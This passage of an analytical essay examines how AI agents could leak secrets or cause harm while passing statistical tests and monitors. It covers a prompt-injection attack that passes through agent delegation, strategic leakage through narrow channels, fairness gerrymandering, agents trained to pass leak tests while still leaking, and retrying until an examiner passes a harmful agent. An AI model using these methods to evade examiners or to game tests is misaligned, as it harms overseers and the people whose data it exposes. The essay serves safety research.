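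Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance, while Kolluri and colleagues report that systems such as CaMeL and FIDES can reduce task completion by up to 30%.

The protection can fail when agents delegate to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarising job applicants. One agent fetched the data and another sent the message, and all three used CaMeL without any extra label checks. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outsider. The coordinating and fetching agents followed their original programs, but the coordinating agent included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the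 request as coming from its user, so it wrote a program that also sent the email.

They prove that, under mild assumptions, this weakness exists in any such hierarchy of two or more agents that uses a tool with untrusted output. Their remedy is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The agents also completed fewer tasks with the remedy, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

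### Whose influence do these systems limit?

All these experiments limit the influence of something other than the AI's own aims.

| System | Influence it limits | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Twin-world training | The user's private circumstances | What a shop or recipient can see |
| AgentSecBench's defences | Text written by outsiders | Secrets and the choice of tools |
| FIDES and CaMeL | Untrusted text and private data | Consequential actions and who receives data |

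None of these experiments tests for low impact, which would require limiting the influence of the AI's own aims on the world. FIDES and CaMeL assume that the planning model is trustworthy. Twin-world training penalises differences between two customers, so it would not penalise an agent that did the same damage to the shop whichever customer it served.

Labels don't extend easily to an untrustworthy planner. If FIDES treated the planning model as an untrusted source, it would have to block every consequential action, because that model proposes them all.

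Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, treat the language model as untrusted. In their design, it can only propose actions from a fixed list, and a conventional program allows or denies each one. They acknowledge that this prevents forbidden actions but not harm through permitted ones, such as a harmful email from someone allowed to send email. An AI that chose freely among 100 permitted actions ten times in a row could follow any of 10²⁰ plans, and its aims would determine which.

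Twin worlds could in principle differ in the agent's aims instead of the customer's secrets. The commission test for shopping assistants could supply such a pair, with the customer as the observer. The penalty would discourage the agent from letting the commission affect its advice. He et al. did not try this. Like the commission test, it would miss any aim that researchers can't vary between the two worlds, such as one the agent acquired during earlier training.

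## Does a small statistical difference mean a small harm?

Training an agent on twin worlds can make the difference an observer sees very small, but a small difference can still be harmful. Unlike random noise, an agent with aims can concentrate all of the permitted difference where it best serves those aims.

Suppose an AI can change 500 votes in an election with 50 million voters in 500 equal districts. If it changes one vote in each district, it will almost certainly not change who wins any seat. If it switches all 500 from the leader to the runner-up in a district where the lead is under 1,000 votes, it changes who wins that seat. The national totals move by 0.001% of the vote in both cases.

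### How much a few bits can reveal

Many systems can't satisfy noninterference, because they have to reveal something about a secret. A password checker must reject wrong passwords, and an election must publish its totals. Researchers in quantitative information flow therefore measure how much such systems reveal. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, measures this by an observer's chance of guessing the whole secret in one try.

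A message of k bits can multiply an observer's chance of guessing the secret by at most 2^k. Before the message arrives, her best chance is V, the probability of the likeliest secret. For any given message, the probability that it arrives and that her best guess is then correct is at most V. There are 2^k possible messages, so her total chance of being right is at most 2^k × V. If the secret is a random six-digit code, a three-bit message raises her chance from one in a million to at most eight in a million.

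Smith prefers this measure to mutual information, the average number of bits revealed, because a program with a low average can still have a high chance of revealing the whole secret. Consider two programs that handle a random 80-bit secret. The first prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last 11 bits. Mutual information rates the first as slightly safer, since it reveals about 10.2 bits on average and the second reveals 11. But the first reveals the whole secret one time in eight, while an observer of the second has only a one in 2⁶⁹ chance of guessing it. Critch's measure of infiltration also uses mutual information, so it has the same weakness.

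*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) extends the guarantee from the whole secret to any fact that depends on it. A leak of k bits, by the paper's measure, multiplies the chance of guessing such a fact by at most 2^k, even if the observer chooses which fact to guess after seeing the message.

A guarantee about every fact is strong, but doubling the chance of a correct guess matters much more for some facts than for others. One bit of information raises the chance of guessing a six-digit code from one in a million to one in 500,000. If the secret is whether someone has a certain illness, and both answers are equally likely beforehand, one bit can raise the chance from 50% to 100%.

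### A sender that chooses what to leak

In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that an agent with aims will use its few bits on facts of the second sort. He starts from a problem that the computer scientist Butler Lampson posed in 1973. A customer gives confidential data to a service program, which sends a bill to the program's owner. The owner needs the bill but has no right to the data, and the bill might reveal some of it. If nobody can rule this out, Lampson advises reducing the number of bits that could get through.

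Nothing directs an ordinary program to leak one part of the customer's record rather than another, so the few bits that leak are probably of little use to anyone. A strategic program could work out that her credit score is the most damaging fact. If the owner would also expect the program to send that fact, the message doesn't have to identify its subject. It can contain just the score, or a single bit indicating whether the score is too low for a loan. The limit on leaked bits therefore doesn't limit the harm a strategic program can do, even when the program stays within it.

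According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on leakage supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The sender isn't strategic.
- The sender and receiver don't share enough background knowledge to settle on the same damaging fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the information content of the most damaging fact.

The third condition often holds when harm requires a lot of data, such as a complete medical history. It rarely holds when a diagnosis or membership of a protected group is enough to cause harm. The condition is also too weak if taken literally. A fact with two equally likely answers contains one bit, so a channel that carries half a bit meets the condition. But a receiver could still use it to guess the answer correctly 89% of the time. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt says the channel must carry almost no information about the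 damaging fact, which is a safer requirement.

His argument applies to limits on the number of bits. A limit on total variation distance is much stricter. If the distribution of bills for customers with low scores is within 0.01 of the distribution for everyone else, seeing a bill can raise the owner's chance of guessing correctly from 50% to at most 50.5%. But somebody has to establish that distance for the best possible observer. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for may find no difference between bills that the owner can easily tell apart.

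### Changing who comes to harm

An AI can also do harm without changing any of the totals an observer sees. As a new example, suppose 100 of a town's 1,000 people come to harm whether the AI is on or off, but turning it on changes which people are harmed. An observer who sees only the total has zero advantage in telling whether the AI is on.

Suppose half of the people are under 50, and half of each age group lives in the centre and half in the suburbs. That makes four groups of 250. With the AI off, 25 people in each group come to harm. With the AI on, 50 younger people in the centre and 50 older people in the suburbs come to harm, and nobody in the other two groups does.

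| What the observer can separate | Harmed, AI off | Harmed, AI on | People harmed only because the AI is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 0 to 100 |
| Younger / older | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 0 to 100 |
| Centre / suburbs | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 0 to 100 |
| Younger in centre / younger in suburbs / older in centre / older in suburbs | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 50 / 0 / 0 / 50 | 50 to 100 |

Adding age to the view reveals nothing, and neither does adding the part of town. Adding both together makes the worlds perfectly distinguishable.

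The ranges in the last column come from formulas that Kallus derived in *What's the Harm?* (2022) for experiments on websites and public programmes. Within each group, the fewest people the AI could have newly harmed is the rise in the number harmed, or zero if there was no rise. The most is the number harmed with the AI on or the number unharmed with it off, whichever is smaller. Adding up the groups' limits gives the range for the town. Kallus proves that these are the tightest limits the data allow, and that adding variables can narrow them. The limits give an exact number only if the variables predict with certainty what would happen to each person in at least one of the worlds. For example, a blood test might identify exactly the 100 people who would come to harm with the AI off. If none of them came to harm with it on, the AI must have newly harmed 100 others.

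Researchers who study discrimination by algorithms call this pattern fairness gerrymandering. In an example from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017), a program approves only black men and white women. It approves half of all men, women, black people and white people, but no black women. This can happen without anyone intending it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common methods for making algorithms fair often succeed for single characteristics but still fail for combinations of them.

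An AI that chose its victims for a purpose would leave a difference that some view could reveal. If it wanted to weaken a political party, it would have to harm more of the party's members than would otherwise have been harmed, and a view that recorded party membership would show this. More generally, the post-processing rule implies that if everything an aim depends on has the same distribution in both worlds, the AI has done nothing to advance that aim.

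The auditor has to know which variables to include, though. Thirty yes/no characteristics divide people into more than a billion groups, so almost every group in a town of 1,000 would be empty. Checking every possible group would also be meaningless. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect program is unfair to the group of people it got wrong, so they check only groups that a simple rule can describe. They prove that finding the worst-treated group is still computationally hard in the worst case, even for quite simple rules. Standard machine-learning methods can often find it in practice, as they did on a crime dataset with 18 protected characteristics.

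*Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) applies the guessing game to predictions about individuals and makes the same choice explicit. Its distinguishers receive information about the person as well as the outcome, and the strength of the guarantee depends on which distinguishers the definition includes.

### Harm that no view reveals

If an AI changes who is harmed purely at random, no choice of variables will reveal the change. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are harmed whether the AI is on or off, and an independent fair lottery picks the victims in each case. Everyone then has a 10% risk either way, and the total variation distance is zero even for an observer who sees everyone's name. Yet about 90 of the 100 people harmed with the AI on would have escaped harm with it off.

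People disagree about whether the AI has harmed those 90 people in a sense that should count against it. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue that it matters what would have happened to each person otherwise. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom then die. Another cures 80% and kills the rest. Both leave 200 dead out of every 1,000 patients, so outcome statistics alone can't distinguish between them. But the first treatment kills nobody, while about 100 of those killed by the second would have recovered without it. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer the first.

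Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call basing treatment decisions on such comparisons "dangerously misguided". *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) gives the practical objection that policies chosen this way will generally let more people die.

The statisticians Gelman and Mikhaeil give an example in which 4,200 people must play Russian roulette, each with one bullet in a gun. If the guns have six chambers, 700 people die, and if they have seven, 600 die. If each person's result with one gun is independent of their result with the other, switching to seven chambers saves 600 people who would have died and kills 500 who would have lived. Someone who considers a death caused by the switch twice as bad as a death it prevents would refuse to switch, and 100 more people would die.

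Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the same weighting can be reasonable in other cases. They replace the guns with a judge's choice between releasing people before trial and demanding cash bail. Bail leads to slightly fewer new arrests overall, but some people are arrested again only because bail was demanded. A judge might accept a few more arrests to avoid harming people through the court's coercion. Koch and colleagues also prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if the preferences cover both what happened and what would have happened. This answers the charge of incoherence, which Sawant and Stensrud had supported with their circle of three treatments, but it doesn't show that anyone ought to have these preferences.

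A low-impact definition that compares probability distributions commits its designers to the critics' position in this dispute, perhaps without their noticing, because it treats the two lotteries as the same.

### When the examiner is the weaker party

Cryptographers use computational indistinguishability to protect honest people from attackers. The honest sender produces the encrypted message, and the attacker is the distinguisher. The message stays safe because the attacker has limited computing power. If attackers get faster computers, the sender can usually switch to a longer key.

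In cryptography, the distinguisher is an attacker, and limits on what it can detect protect the system's users. When people test an AI, they are the distinguishers, so their limits protect the AI from detection. Cryptographers can lengthen a key to make an attacker's task harder, but this doesn't help people who are trying to detect a difference in an AI's behaviour.

A failed search for differences is also weaker evidence in AI than in cryptography. Experts may spend years trying to break the same published algorithm, and their failures are some reason to trust it. An AI's behaviour can change with every new version, so failing to find a problem in one version is weak evidence about the next. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that models can have some hidden properties that no efficient test can detect.

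Schroeder de Witt doubts that better AI will help the examiners as much as it helps the agents they monitor. He argues that better monitors mainly reduce the amount of information that gets through, while better agents get more out of whatever remains. This is an argument about incentives, not a measurement, and it leaves out the advantage examiners have in controlling what the AI receives. If the service program never gets the customer's credit score or anything that predicts it, it can't reveal her score, however capable it is.

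### Training to pass the test

A very accurate test can still fail when a developer uses it to select an AI. Suppose a developer generates a million versions of an agent, of which 10,000 are harmful. The test passes every harmless version and catches 99.9% of the harmful ones, so 990,000 harmless versions and 10 harmful ones pass. If the developer picks one at random, the chance of getting a harmful one is about one in 99,000. But if the developer picks the version with the highest task score, and harmful shortcuts produce the highest scores, the developer will pick one of the 10 harmful versions.

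Reinforcement learning is a search of this kind. It reinforces whatever behaviour gets the reward, so the agent doesn't need to understand the test or want to cheat. He et al. saw this when they rewarded a shopping agent for not naming its customer's private details. After 16 training steps, the agent satisfied that test, naming the details in only 2% of episodes. But it still leaked them, giving a distinguisher an advantage of between 0.31 and 0.88. The advantage reached zero only after step 21, when the agent stopped answering the shop's assistant altogether.

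An agent trained against a two-world test could fail in the same way. If the test compared the number of people harmed in each age group and each part of town, the pattern in the table would get a perfect score. Training would then not discourage the pattern, and would favour it if harming those particular people helped the agent with its task.

### Defences against an agent with aims

Limiting the ratio between probabilities for every event, as differential privacy does, is a good defence against an agent that concentrates its influence, because the probability of whichever event it picks can rise by only a small factor. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a person whose risk of harm was 10% would have a risk of at most about 11.1%. In the town of 1,000 people, the AI could shift at most about five expected cases of harm from some people to others. If the same limit applied to how much a bill may depend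 on the customer's credit score, an owner with a 50% chance of correctly guessing whether the score was low could raise that chance to at most 52.5%. Keeping ε this small over thousands of actions is difficult.

A definition can also assume a distinguisher with unlimited computing power, so that effects count even if they are hard to find. Smith does this by assuming that an observer can work out everything a message implies, however long it takes. But even an unlimited distinguisher has only the information in the view. If the view leaves out party membership and everything related to it, the distinguisher can't detect that the AI has targeted a party.

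With a limit on actions, such as a quantilizer's, nobody has to choose those variables, because the limit also covers every consequence of an action, including harm to any named individual or group. But the limit has to be tight. Suppose a quantilizer has access to a secret that the trusted person doesn't know. Each of its actions is at most 1/q times as likely as the person's, so by the same reasoning as in Smith's bound, one action can raise an observer's chance of guessing the secret at most 1/q-fold. With q = 0.01, that is equivalent to 6.6 bits, enough to reveal several yes/no facts, and even q = 0.5 allows one bit.

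The most practical safeguard is to use examiners that were not used in training and are more capable than those that were. In the harder shop, gpt-oss-120b, which was not used in training, had an advantage of only 0.041 against the agent that He and colleagues had protected. The observer they trained on that agent's behaviour had an advantage of only 0.002, but the same kind of observer reached 0.863 against an unprotected agent. The 0.863 result makes the 0.002 result more convincing, because it shows that an observer trained this way can find leaks when they are easy to find.

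An examiner stops being independent once developers react to its results. Suppose a harmful agent has a 5% chance of passing each test, and the developers retrain and retest it until it passes or they have tried 20 times. It will pass with a probability of about 64%, even if each version is no better than the last. To guard against this, the developers would need new examiners or a strict limit on attempts.

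Kearns and colleagues instead let the auditor adapt, in a game where it repeatedly looks for the group that a program treats worst and a learner adjusts the program in response. They prove that this leads to the best program that is fair to all the groups they consider, if both players can solve their learning problems. An auditor for a capable AI would similarly have to be able to find whatever the AI had learned to exploit.

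Schroeder de Witt would also limit what anyone can do with the information that gets through. For example, a company could send an AI's yes/no answers only to an employee with authority to reorder office supplies. An answer might still contain a hidden bit, but the employee's limited authority would limit the damage as long as no one else received it.
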